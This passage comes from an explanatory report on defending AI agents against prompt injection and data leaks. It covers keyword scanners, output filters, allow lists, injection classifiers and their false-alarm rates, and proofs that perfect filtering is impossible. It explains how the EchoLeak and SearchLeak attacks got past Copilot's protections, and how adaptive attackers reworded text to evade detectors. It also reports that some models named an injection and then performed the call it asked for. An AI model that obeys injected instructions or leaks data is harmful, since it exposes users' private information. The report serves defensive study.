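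That test may overstate the scanner's false alarm rate. The comparison group included sessions where someone had tampered with the server but the attack had not taken effect, so some of the "false" alarms may have been correct. King and colleagues also ran the scanner without its optional language model.

The result for mcp-scan depends even more on the choice of test. The 120 servers covered twelve categories of attack, with ten servers in each, and only one category was poisoned tool metadata. All four servers that mcp-scan detected had poisoned tool descriptions. When Xing and colleagues tested it on tool descriptions alone, with a language model assisting it, it caught 86% of attacks. The scanner has to launch a server to inspect its tools, so any malicious start-up code runs before the scan finishes, although *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of MCP defences, describes mcp-scan as inspecting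 configurations and tool metadata before execution.

The figures from Rai and *Beyond Pattern Matching* are the best evidence that patterns can catch a fair share of injections without flagging most harmless text. Both sets of figures come from tests on text generated by language models, which is probably more uniform than what real attackers write, and Rai's generator included some stock injection phrases. The attacks in *Beyond Pattern Matching* were paraphrases, yet the engine caught all 18 that tried to steal data, misuse tools or change the model's role, perhaps because some requests are hard to make without certain words. It caught only one of six attempts to extract the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. The engine also had a component besides its regular expressions, so its results are only partly due to the patterns.

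Some harmful text contains no pattern that a scanner can match. Rai tested regular expressions on 300 passages that contained false facts but no instructions, and the expressions caught none of them.

All these tests used fixed sets of attacks. Several of the scanners are open source, so an attacker can run them on a draft and reword it until nothing matches. The scanners would therefore likely detect fewer attacks from someone who does this than the rates in the table suggest.

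### When harmless text matches

A keyword pattern cannot distinguish between giving an instruction and mentioning one. A security report that quotes an attack contains the same words as the attack, and a customer's note asking the shop to ignore an earlier message might contain them too.

Rai measured this with 120 pairs of texts that shared a sentence, which was harmless in one text and an attack in the other. An order to delete earlier output, for example, is normal in a disk-utility manual but suspicious in a news story. The regular expressions classified both texts correctly in only 17.5% of pairs. A filter that checked only the shared sentence would have scored zero, so the correct answers must have depended on the surrounding text.

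Trained detectors can also mistake harmless text for an attack. Corll's learned model, which scores short fragments of words, flagged 51.9% of a set of harmless security documents. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), ordinary words such as "internal" and "hidden" made a simple word-based model more likely to classify text as an injection.

Behaviour that matches a rule can also be innocent. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which presents a library of skills for research agents, reports that three scanner rules systematically raise false alarms. They flag skills that read their own access key and then call their own service, as many skills are supposed to do. The maintainers ask users to check each finding against the skill before acting on it. This is better than ignoring the scanner, because another rule with "exfiltration" in its name found a real problem, which the maintainers fixed.

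Such checks take time. Most tickets, documents and tool descriptions are harmless, so even a modest false alarm rate can leave staff with far more false alerts than real ones.

### Scanning the hostile ticket

The shop could scan the hostile ticket when `read_ticket` returns it. If the attacker pasted in a well-known injection phrase, the scanner would probably catch it. But the attacker only has to request other customers' records, and can do that with words like "customer", "order" and "email". The shop can't block those words, because legitimate tickets often contain them.

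Errico and colleagues describe a very similar attack on a support agent, in which the ticket presents its request as a way to help with a fault. They argue that input validation cannot protect against well-formed text that carries malicious instructions. The NSA recommends keyword scanning but also warns that generated text may look benign and still "carry hidden logic".

If the shop automatically replies that a matching ticket was blocked, the attacker will know to try different wording. The shop could instead hold the ticket for a staff member without telling the sender, but this would delay some honest customers.

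Scanning the email before it goes out is more useful, because the shop knows the format of its customer numbers. A rule could stop any email that contains a customer number other than the recipient's. This would catch a plain copy of the stolen records however the attacker had worded the ticket. A canary token in a fake customer's record would catch an attempt to copy the whole database, but not the theft of one real customer's order. Both checks would miss an email that listed only real customers' names and addresses.

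## Output filtering by length, structure, content and destination

A rule that blocks an email containing another customer's number is a simple output filter. Other filters limit a text's length, check its structure, remove links and images, or restrict where the text can be sent. Output filters apply to three streams of text, and a filter that works well on one may do little on another.

### Three streams of output

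A filter on the results a server returns to the model can cap their length, check their structure against a schema, remove links and hidden text, and redact data the task doesn't need. These checks make injection less likely and keep one huge result from filling the context. Redaction also reduces later leaks, because the model can't pass on data that never entered its context.

The arguments a model passes to a tool are model output, and when the tool sends messages, they may be the last text the company can check before data leaves. A filter can check each argument's type, format and range, and compare a recipient or web address with a list. These checks reduce exfiltration and unintended actions. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients show the arguments to the user before a call, to avoid malicious or accidental leaks.

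When a person reads the model's final answer, the main leak risk is from links and images, because displaying or clicking them can contact an outside server. If the answer goes to another agent, it can carry an injection into that agent's context. The NSA warns that agents have produced outputs that a later agent could mistake for instructions, so the receiving agent needs to check the answer as it would a tool result.

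A company that filters only an agent's final answers will miss leaks through tools. For example, an agent that leaks data by email has already sent it when the filter checks the final answer.

### Length caps

Red Hat recommends that servers truncate or reject extremely large results to avoid flooding the model or the network. Rejection is often safer for structured data, because a model that receives half a list of orders may treat it as the whole list. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of a flaw in Microsoft's AI assistant, suggests flagging unusually long answers to short questions and long strings that look random, which may be encoded data.

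A length cap limits how much data can leak at once. If each of the shop's order records takes 100 characters, an email limit of 2,000 characters still allows about 20 records. A password-reset code or a short injection fits under any practical limit. Length caps are therefore most useful against floods and bulk theft.

### Validation against a schema

An output schema describes the fields in a tool's result and the type of each. MCP makes these schemas optional. If a server provides one, its structured results must conform to it, and clients should check that they do. For compatibility with older clients, the specification recommends that servers also return a copy of structured data as plain text. The schema doesn't apply to that copy, so a host that validates the structured data should give the model the version it validated.

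Suppose that the schema for the shop's `read_ticket` tool requires a whole number for the ticket, a customer number in the usual format, a category from a list of five, and a message of up to 2,000 characters. This result is valid:

```json
{
  "ticket_id": 5512,
  "customer_id": "C-1042",
  "category": "late_delivery",
  "message": "My parcel is late. [hidden request to the model]"
}
```

The bracketed words stand for the attacker's instruction to the agent. The `message` field passes the validator, which checks that it is a string of permitted length. The first three fields leave no room for a sentence, but restricting the fourth in the same way would prevent customers from explaining their problems to the shop. The MCP specification's example output schema has a similar gap. It requires numbers for temperature and humidity but accepts any string as the weather description.

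Reddy and Gujral conclude that schema validation can't reliably stop prompt injection, because natural language has no fixed structure to check. Validation still reduces the number of places where an attacker can hide an instruction, so the shop can concentrate its other checks on the message field.

Schemas are more effective on arguments, because the developer decides what a tool needs to receive. Red Hat recommends numbers, identifiers and simple strings over free text where possible. If a parameter should hold an email address but contains several sentences, the server should reject or clean it. Narrow parameters also limit leaks, because a field with five permitted values can carry only a little over two bits per call.

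The check has to cover every parameter. The NSA describes an attack on a mathematics tool in which the sum and its answer both look valid, but the attacker manipulates a separate "context" parameter to make the tool read or write files. It recommends checking arguments against expected ranges and the environment in which the tool will run, as well as a schema.

### Links and remote images

A web address can carry data as well as name a destination. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that if an attacker gets a model to request an address containing private information, the information appears in the logs of the attacker's server. A link normally leaks data only when someone clicks it, but an image can leak data without a click because the browser requests it automatically.

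Messaging apps such as Telegram and Slack can remove this difference between links and images by showing previews of linked pages. PromptArmor, a security company, points out that fetching a preview makes the same type of network request as a click. An agent that answers through such an app can leak data through an ordinary link as soon as its message appears.

The simplest defence is to display answers as plain text, but users often want working links to sources. A filter can instead remove links and images that point to unapproved domains, but to do this reliably it must recognise every way of writing a link that the display software accepts. Reddy and Gujral recommend permitting only a few safe kinds of formatting and discarding everything else, so that unfamiliar kinds of link are removed by default.

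Microsoft changed its products after the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak through images. Microsoft (2025) says it blocked that technique and then looked for variants, which led it to block certain untrusted links as well.

### Data loss prevention and redaction

Data loss prevention (DLP) software looks for sensitive data and blocks or redacts it. It can recognise some data, such as card numbers, by its format, with the same strengths and weaknesses as other pattern matching. It can also use labels attached to documents. Microsoft's Purview service, for example, lets a company prevent its Copilot assistant from summarising files with certain labels. Labels work regardless of how a document is worded, but they protect only the documents that have them.

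The best place to redact is usually the tool result. Red Hat suggests removing secrets and personal data from database results because an attacker could use an injection to try to extract them in a later step. The shop's `query_orders` tool could return an order's status and expected delivery date but leave out the address and telephone number. A filter on the outgoing email is less reliable, since the model can reword or translate the data first. However, an agent that never receives the address can't help a customer correct it.

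The same principle applies to tools that other companies run. Microsoft says in an account of its internal use of MCP that it trims the context to what a task requires and never sends third-party servers the full transcript. It also watches for unusually large or sensitive data in calls, and for outgoing data that doesn't match a tool's declared purpose. A weather tool needs a place name, so a call that sends it three pages of text deserves attention even if the text contains no recognisable secret.

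### Lists of allowed destinations

An outgoing proxy can restrict a server to an allow list of destinations. For an AI application that runs in a browser, the equivalent is a content security policy, which lists the domains a page may load images and other material from. Microsoft also limits its internal MCP servers to approved outbound destinations.

OpenAI gives two reasons why a list of trusted websites isn't enough for an agent that browses the web. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request can start at a trusted domain and end at the attacker's server. A strict list also produces frequent warnings about harmless sites, and people learn to click through them.

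OpenAI's solution is to check the exact address against an index of public addresses, which an independent crawler builds without access to users' conversations or accounts. An address in the index existed independently of the conversation and is much less likely to contain the user's private data, so the agent can load it automatically. If the address isn't there, the system either prompts the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning and lets them decide.

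This check protects against leaks through the address itself. OpenAI says the check doesn't make the page trustworthy, so the agent may still read an injection there. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, says small leaks also remain possible and suggests limiting repeat visits to the same address within a session. It also warns that some developers at OpenAI may not know about the check and may build features without it.

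An allow list entry for a whole domain permits everything the domain's services can do, which may include publishing text or forwarding requests. An entry for one address, account or recipient permits much less, but somebody has to maintain a longer list.

### Judging text and restricting data

Some output filters try to judge what a text means, while others ignore the meaning and restrict where data can go. Microsoft draws a related distinction between probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which can guarantee that a particular attack fails. It prefers deterministic defences where available, but says that detecting indirect prompt injection with certainty is still an open research problem.

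OpenAI has moved towards restriction for a different reason. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. One example from 2025, which looked like a routine work email about a company restructuring, succeeded 50% of the time in testing with one particular user request. OpenAI says systems that classify incoming text as malicious or normal usually miss such attacks, because spotting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

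OpenAI's alternative is to look for dangerous combinations of a source and a sink. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as a web page or email. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances, such as sending information to a third party. The system can restrict the sink without deciding whether the source is trustworthy. OpenAI compares this to how companies manage human support staff. A company expects customers to sometimes deceive its employees, so its software limits how much they can refund each customer.

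ChatGPT has a mechanism, Safe Url, designed to detect when information from a conversation would be sent to a third party. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission. OpenAI says most attacks it knows of fail earlier because the model refuses, but its post gives no figures for the refusals or Safe Url.

Restrictions reduce what an agent can do, and somebody has to choose them in advance. They suit a support agent with three tools better than a research agent that may need any page on the web. An allow list also fails if an address on it forwards data to the attacker.

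### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

This problem was part of EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2025-32711). Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could send an employee an email that Copilot might later retrieve while answering a question. The email could then cause Copilot to leak other data from its context. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

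Copilot had several relevant protections. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the discoverers' account, names four that the researchers got past:

- A classifier was supposed to detect injections before they reached the model. It missed an email that read like instructions to a human colleague.
- A filter removed external links from Copilot's answers, but it didn't recognise every form of link.
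- The browser's content security policy allowed images only from listed domains. One of the listed Microsoft services would fetch outside content on request, so it could act as a relay.
- Copilot normally mentioned the sources of an answer, which might have alerted the employee. The researchers could stop it from mentioning the email.

The full attack required more than one protection to fail. Without the relay, for example, the browser would have refused to contact the attacker's server, and a leak would have required a click. The protections covered different stages of the attack, as advice on layered security recommends, but each had a gap, and the researchers bypassed all four. Two of them, the link filter and the browser policy, were fixed rules, so the difficulty of judging text doesn't fully explain the failure.

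The browser policy shows how broad an allow list can become. The version Ravia published has 29 entries, 11 of which cover every subdomain of a domain. Reddy and Gujral recommend allowing only the company's own domains and avoiding such broad entries. Allowing only the company's own domains wouldn't have been enough here, because the relay was Microsoft's own service. Someone also had to check what each listed service could do with a request.

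Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and both companies disclosed it on 11 June. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and the GCVE vulnerability database entry (2025) records no exploitation. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft's score was higher because it considered the damage to extend beyond the vulnerable component. Microsoft also classed the flaw as a failure to neutralise special elements in output that another component uses, which is a failure of output filtering.

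Public information about the fix is limited. Reddy and Gujral, who worked only from published material, say that Copilot now strips some kinds of links and embedded images from incoming external content. They also relay reports of new options for keeping external communications out of certain contexts. These options address a deeper cause, because they can keep a stranger's text out of a context that contains confidential files. They also make Copilot less useful when the answer to a question is in a stranger's email.

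Ravia says that, to the researchers' knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Keeping labelled files away from Copilot might still have reduced what it could leak. Aim sells protection against this kind of attack, so it has a reason to emphasise the limits of existing tools. However, Microsoft's critical rating supports Aim's account of the severity.

A similar combination of weaknesses appeared a year later in SearchLeak, a one-click flaw in Copilot's enterprise search that Varonis, another security company, disclosed in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, Copilot filtered its output only after it had finished generating the answer, but the browser displayed the text as it arrived, so a request could leave before the filter ran. The browser policy again trusted a Microsoft domain, this time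 Bing, that could relay the request. Microsoft's advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), reports that the company has fully mitigated the flaw and that nobody exploited it.

Fixing a particular relay after EchoLeak therefore didn't remove the general weakness. To remove it, a company would have to check every listed service that can fetch, forward or publish content, and check again when those services change. Filters also have to run before any part of an answer reaches the screen, even if this delays the answer.

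### Filtering the support agent's email

The shop's `send_email` tool is useful, but it is also the most likely route for a leak. In the tool's simplest form, the model chooses the recipient, subject and body. The shop can remove the choice of recipient by having the tool accept a ticket number instead and look up the customer's address. A hidden instruction then can't redirect the message to a new address, which is what the text in Invariant Labs' poisoned adding tool did.

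A list of allowed recipients doesn't stop the hostile ticket. The attacker wrote to the shop as a customer, so the attacker's address is the approved destination for the reply, and the agent would be allowed to email stolen records there.

The shop therefore has to check the data and the recipient together. Each record from `query_orders` has an owner, and the host can track which owners' records have entered the context during a task. If any of them belongs to someone other than the recipient, the host holds the email. Unlike a search for customer numbers, this check works even if the model has replaced the numbers with names or translated the whole message. FIDES, a research system from Microsoft, applies a more general form of this idea, known as information-flow control.

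The ownership check will sometimes hold a legitimate email, for example when one customer has ordered a gift for another or a staff member has asked the agent to compare two orders. A shop that already limits `query_orders` to the ticket's author avoids most of these cases, so the check is more useful to a shop whose staff need wider searches.

The shop could then use rule-based filters to cap the length of the body, forbid attachments and allow only plain text without images. If customers need a tracking link, the tool can build it from a fixed address and a validated tracking number, so that the model never writes the link. For routine replies, the model could choose a template and fill in a date, which would leave very little room for stolen data. The shop would still need free text for unusual complaints.

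Those unusual replies are the best candidates for human approval. In Outlook, Copilot can draft an email, but the user must approve and send it. Microsoft says this can be a very effective protection, though it is less convenient. A staff member at the shop may not notice that an order number belongs to someone else, so the approval screen should show whose records the agent used, next to the recipient's name and the full text.

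## Injection classifiers and attackers who adapt

An injection classifier has to judge from the wording alone whether a text is an attack, whereas the ownership check on the shop's outgoing email doesn't need to interpret what a customer wrote. The classifier can recognise some reworded attacks that a keyword scanner would miss, but it also misses some attacks and flags some harmless texts, and attackers can search for texts that it gets wrong.

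### Training, scores and thresholds

Developers train a classifier on texts labelled as harmless or as injections. They usually start with a small language model already trained on ordinary text, then adjust its weights until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The classifier gives each new text a score between 0 and 1. The operator sets a threshold, often 0.5, and the system blocks or flags any text that scores above it.

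The usual measures of a classifier's performance are:

- Recall is the share of malicious texts that the classifier flags, or true alarms / (true alarms + missed attacks).
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, or false alarms / (false alarms + harmless texts passed).
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are malicious, or true alarms / (true alarms + false alarms).

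A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but can miss many more attacks. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen classifiers on tool results from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated office, travel and banking tasks. At its default threshold, one classifier, PIGuard, caught about three quarters of the injected results but flagged a fifth of the harmless ones. At a threshold where it flagged only 1% of the harmless results, it caught 2.1% of the injected ones.

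### Ten attacks among a million tool results

Even a 1% false positive rate is high when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents receive 1,000,000 tool results a day, of which 10 are malicious, and a classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Each day the classifier would flag about 9 of the malicious results and about 10,000 harmless ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
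| Flagged | 9 | about 10,000 | about 10,009 |
| Passed | 1 | about 989,990 | about 989,991 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier catches nine of the ten attacks, but only about one in 1,100 alarms is a real attack, a precision of 0.09%. If each alarm took one minute to check, the day's alarms would take 167 hours, a full day's work for 21 people.

An alarm is still informative, because it multiplies the odds that a text is malicious by 90 (recall divided by the false positive rate). But the odds start at about 1 in 100,000, so they rise only to about 1 in 1,100. For half of the alarms to be real, the classifier would need a false positive rate of about 0.0009%, or nine false alarms per million harmless results. Precision also depends on how common attacks are. With 1,000 malicious results a day instead of 10, the same classifier would have a precision of about 8%.

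Accuracy, the share of all texts classified correctly, doesn't show this problem. A program that never raised an alarm would be 99.999% accurate on the company's traffic, compared with only 99% for the useful classifier. Xing and colleagues report 96.01% accuracy for the trained detector in MCP-Guard, but a company can't work out from that figure alone how many of its alarms would be false.

If the company blocked flagged results automatically instead of having staff check them, it would stop about 10,000 harmless results a day. Many tasks depend on several results. If each task needed ten, and false alarms were independent, a 1% false alarm rate would interrupt nearly 10% of harmless tasks.

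### How classifiers perform on agents' own traffic

Liu measured false alarms by replaying the correct tool calls for each benchmark task without running a model, which produced results with no injections. Liu then planted attacks in the data, replayed the same calls and labelled every result that changed as injected. A second benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Liu put attacks in its product names, which a marketplace seller could write. A third, BIPIA, hides attacks in emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

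The table shows six of the fifteen classifiers. The first two columns use each classifier's default threshold, and a task counts as stopped if the classifier flags any of the task's harmless results. The recall columns use the threshold that gave a 1% false positive rate on that benchmark.

| Classifier | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA |
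|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

A company that chose a classifier by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which would stop most of the harmless AgentDojo tasks. PIGuard gave its maximum score of 1.00 to a message that only confirmed a password update.

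Liu traced much of the difference to training data. PIGuard's published training set contains 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. It also contains 53 of the 62 attack instructions used in the τ-bench test, but as short prompts rather than inside tool results. Having seen those instructions didn't help PIGuard, which caught 52.1% of the results containing them and 55.8% of the results containing attacks it hadn't seen. Horizon-Labs, which led on both agent benchmarks, had trained on injections planted in documents and tool responses. Training examples seem to help when they look like the text the classifier will check.

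Sheltron accepts a label for where a text came from, which can also affect its results. When Liu labeled harmless τ-bench results as tool results instead of "other", the share that Sheltron flagged fell from 85.6% to 4.4%. More context did not always help. When Liu gave two general-purpose models of 7 and 8 billion parameters both the user's request and the tool result, they caught 54 to 78% of injections on the agent benchmarks, less than the best small classifiers.

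A classifier that raises no false alarms in a test may still raise many in use. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 raised none on 1,533 harmless τ-bench results. By a standard statistical rule, that result is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.2%, which would mean some 2,000 false alarms a day in the example above. A company would need to test the classifier on a much larger sample of its own traffic to find out whether the number of false alarms was manageable.

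Liu used only fixed attacks and set the 1% thresholds on the test data. Both choices favour the classifiers, and Liu describes the detection rates as upper bounds.

### Attackers who revise their text

An adaptive attacker knows or can probe a defence and adjusts to it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences against adaptive attacks. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

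Four of the twelve were detectors placed around an agent. The automated attacker received the detector's confidence score and decision, and could observe how the agent responded. One language model repeatedly revised the injected text based on earlier failures, and another rated the new versions. The attacker could make up to 800 attempts in each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The fixed attack in the table is a standard AgentDojo template.

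| Detector | User tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on Gemini but only 29% of the adaptive ones. The fixed attack also never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a detector, so a company that tested only with that attack would have concluded that the model was safe on its own. The reported attack success rate for GPT-5 Mini is higher with Protect AI than without it, but Nasr and colleagues left some attack goals out of the higher figure, so the difference doesn't show that the detector did harm.

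All the detectors except PromptGuard also made Gemini much less useful. Protect AI and PIGuard each cut the share of tasks it completed by nearly half. Raising the threshold for blocking would restore some of that usefulness but also let more attacks through.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants didn't know whether a defence was in place, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. People and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in all 29, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison somewhat favours the people, since many of them worked on each scenario and the search had only one run.

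Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary business messages, much like the social engineering OpenAI describes, and a detector couldn't flag them without also flagging many harmless messages.

Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, tested six detectors. They could download five and read their confidence scores, but saw only the decision from the sixth, Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield. They assumed no limit on queries. Starting from 476 known injections, they changed either the characters or the choice of words, and counted a success when the detector labelled the changed text harmless. They ran the injection tests on five of the six detectors.

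| Detector | Evasion by altered characters | Evasion by altered words |
|---|---|---|
| Vijil | 88.0% | 14.8% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 77.3% | 95.2% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 72.0% | 62.9% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 70.4% | 2.8% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 20.3% | 67.9% |

These are averages over several techniques, and an attacker would use whichever worked best. Protect AI's second version handled altered characters best but did poorly against altered words, while Meta's detector had the opposite weakness. A company that tested only one class of attack could easily choose the wrong product. The evasion rates also don't measure harm, because text that passes the detector may still fail to influence the model.

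These tests gave attackers more feedback than many would have, since someone who emails a support desk will rarely receive a confidence score. But attackers can download many detectors for free and practise on them, as they can with the open-source keyword scanners. Hackett and colleagues used scores from the second version of Protect AI's detector to decide which words to change in texts aimed at Azure. This improved seven of their eight word-level methods by up to about 10 percentage points.

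Nasr and colleagues tested how much it helps an attacker to know how a defence works. They used MELON, which runs an agent a second time without the user's request and treats tool calls that appear in both runs as a sign of injection. On the model Llama 3.3 70B, their search for attacks succeeded 95% of the time with full knowledge of the defence and 76% of the time without it, so keeping the design secret helped but did not stop most attacks.

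Tests are starting to include attackers who revise their text. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) includes one for web-browsing agents. The attack starts with an injection already on the page. If that fails, a model reviews the agent's response and rewrites the injection. The researchers define success before each attack and check the agent's final answer, the changes it made, or both. This avoids the weakness of counting only whether a text got past a detector.

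### Poisoned tools and newer models

The detectors and models in the 2025 studies are now old, and newer models resist many attacks without a separate classifier. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in July 2026. They assumed the user had installed the attacker's MCP server beside a legitimate one. The attacker controlled the malicious server's tool descriptions, schemas and responses, but couldn't change the user's message, the system prompt or the application's code.

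Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that produced a verdict. The rate was 0.4% for Claude Fable 5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 12.4% for GPT-5.5 and 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. An attack counted as successful if, for example, the agent called a tool with the attacker's address in the arguments. The researchers confirmed that a planted secret had reached their server in only 12.1% of the successful attacks. That figure understates the danger because many of the malicious tools in the test recorded a call without sending anything over the network.

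The scenarios were fixed, so Fable's 0.4% doesn't show how well it would resist an attacker who revised each failed attempt. The figure also excludes runs in which the provider's content filter refused the request. It would be 13.5% if all of Fable's excluded runs counted as successful attacks.

Shaikh and Montaruli also tested a pattern-based scanner of the kind that security advice recommends for tool descriptions. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions. A trained classifier might do better, but none of the twelve setups they tested (eleven agent frameworks and a direct connection to the model) deliberately checked descriptions for injections. Shaikh and Montaruli filed five vulnerability reports, and vendors rejected all of them.

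Some models flagged an attack and carried it out anyway. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model wrote that it had found a prompt injection and then made the tool call specified in the injection. A model's written warning therefore doesn't prove that it has refused, and the host still has to block the call.

The evidence conflicts on whether the software around a model makes much difference. Nine of Shaikh and Montaruli's twelve setups had overall success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Huang and colleagues tried four poisoned tools in each of seven MCP clients in November 2025 and concluded that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. All four attacks succeeded fully in Cursor, while Claude Desktop fully stopped three and limited the fourth. The two studies tested different kinds of software, which helps reconcile their findings. Huang and colleagues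 tested finished products with their own permission settings and dialogs, and Cursor ran with its default choice of models. Shaikh and Montaruli mostly tested programming libraries, to which developers would still have to add such protections.

Better models don't fix weaknesses in the way tools are registered. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared older and newer models on WebMCP, which lets web pages offer tools to agents. The newer models were usually more resistant to attacks that relied on a persuasive tool description, and the average success rate of one such attack fell from 35% to 17%. But two attacks that exploited the registration mechanism still succeeded 94% and 100% of the time on the newer models.

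### What mathematics says about filtering

The tests show that particular detectors fail, but a better one might still succeed. Two theoretical papers argue that no filter can give a general guarantee. Both focus on people who try to get forbidden material out of a model, but their reasoning also applies to hostile tool results and leaks.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, start with Rice's theorem, a classical result in computer science that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Models read and write programs, so a filter that had to judge what any program would do would face the same limit. The theorem applies to computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real inputs and computers are finite, though the long struggle to detect computer viruses suggests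 that the practical problem is hard too.

Their second argument also works for texts of limited length. Suppose a filter checks only a model's output and must block any text from which the recipient could recover forbidden content. The model can apply any reversible transformation to its output, and the recipient may know how to reverse it. For any allowed text *a* and any forbidden text *b*, some reversible transformation turns *b* into *a*. A recipient of *a* might therefore be able to recover *b*, so the filter must block *a*. This holds for every allowed text, so the filter has to block everything or allow everything.

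The proof requires the model to carry out any transformation correctly and the filter to block any text that somebody could possibly decode. It doesn't rule out a filter that stops most real leaks. It also doesn't strictly cover a filter that can see the model's instructions as well as its output, so the shop has a reason to check emails at the host, which has the whole context, as well as at the mail server.

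Glukhov and colleagues also show that if a filter judges each answer separately, a person can collect several harmless answers and combine them into something harmful. Even a filter that permits only two different outputs lets the model reveal one bit of a secret per exchange, so the shop's fixed email templates would slow a leak but not prevent it.

The argument is limited because the person has to know how the parts fit together. Every forbidden document consists of harmless letters, but someone who could put them in the right order would already know the document. Extracting a secret bit by bit also depends on getting instructions past any check on the input. With tools, software can combine the parts without a person, for example when an email program assembles a message from parts that looked harmless separately. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a computer security problem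 and controlling which data and tools untrusted text can affect.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, base their main result on the difference in computing power between a filter and a model. They use a time-lock puzzle, which someone can create quickly but nobody else can solve without a long series of calculations. One such puzzle asks for

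r^(2^t) mod n

where *n* is the product of two large secret primes. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut to the answer. As far as cryptographers know, everyone else has to square a number *t* times, one step after another, and more computers working in parallel don't help.

Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is some model and some source of harmful prompts that a filter much faster than the model can't tell from the harmless ones. In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful instruction so that only the answer to a puzzle can decrypt it, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted instruction in the seemingly random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and read the instruction, but the filter doesn't.

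The result depends on several assumptions:

- Secure time-lock puzzles exist.
- The filter runs much faster than the model.
- Harmless prompts vary enough to hide an encrypted message.
- The model is one that the researchers constructed to find the hidden message, solve the puzzle and follow the instruction.
- The filter can't examine the model's internal workings.

The speed assumption fits current practice, since Liu's fifteen classifiers had at most 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading model. The assumption about the model is much less realistic, because no ordinary model is known to search its input for such puzzles. Ball and colleagues answer that flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them. They also prove versions of their result in which the model and the attacker share a secret or the model publishes an encryption key. Those versions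 apply to much more powerful filters but require a model that cooperates with the attacker.

Their result on output filters holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. It assumes that the harm in an output can be hidden so that nobody can recognise it efficiently by reading. That might be true of a complicated business plan with a damaging consequence, but it isn't true of an email that contains another customer's order number, because a simple program can check for that.

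Together, the proofs rule out a perfect filter under their assumptions, but they don't show how often existing filters will fail. They also don't rule out filters that examine a model's internal activity, filters as capable as the model, or systems that accept only a few kinds of input, such as the shop's five ticket categories.

### Layers that fail together

The best argument for classifiers is that they don't have to be perfect, because they make attacks harder and a company can combine them with other controls. The results from Nasr and colleagues partly support this. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, in scenarios where their search succeeded, it needed a median of 13 attempts to find its first successful text without a detector and 46 with PIGuard. The extra attempts give the company more chances to notice the attacker, but they take an automated attacker little effort.

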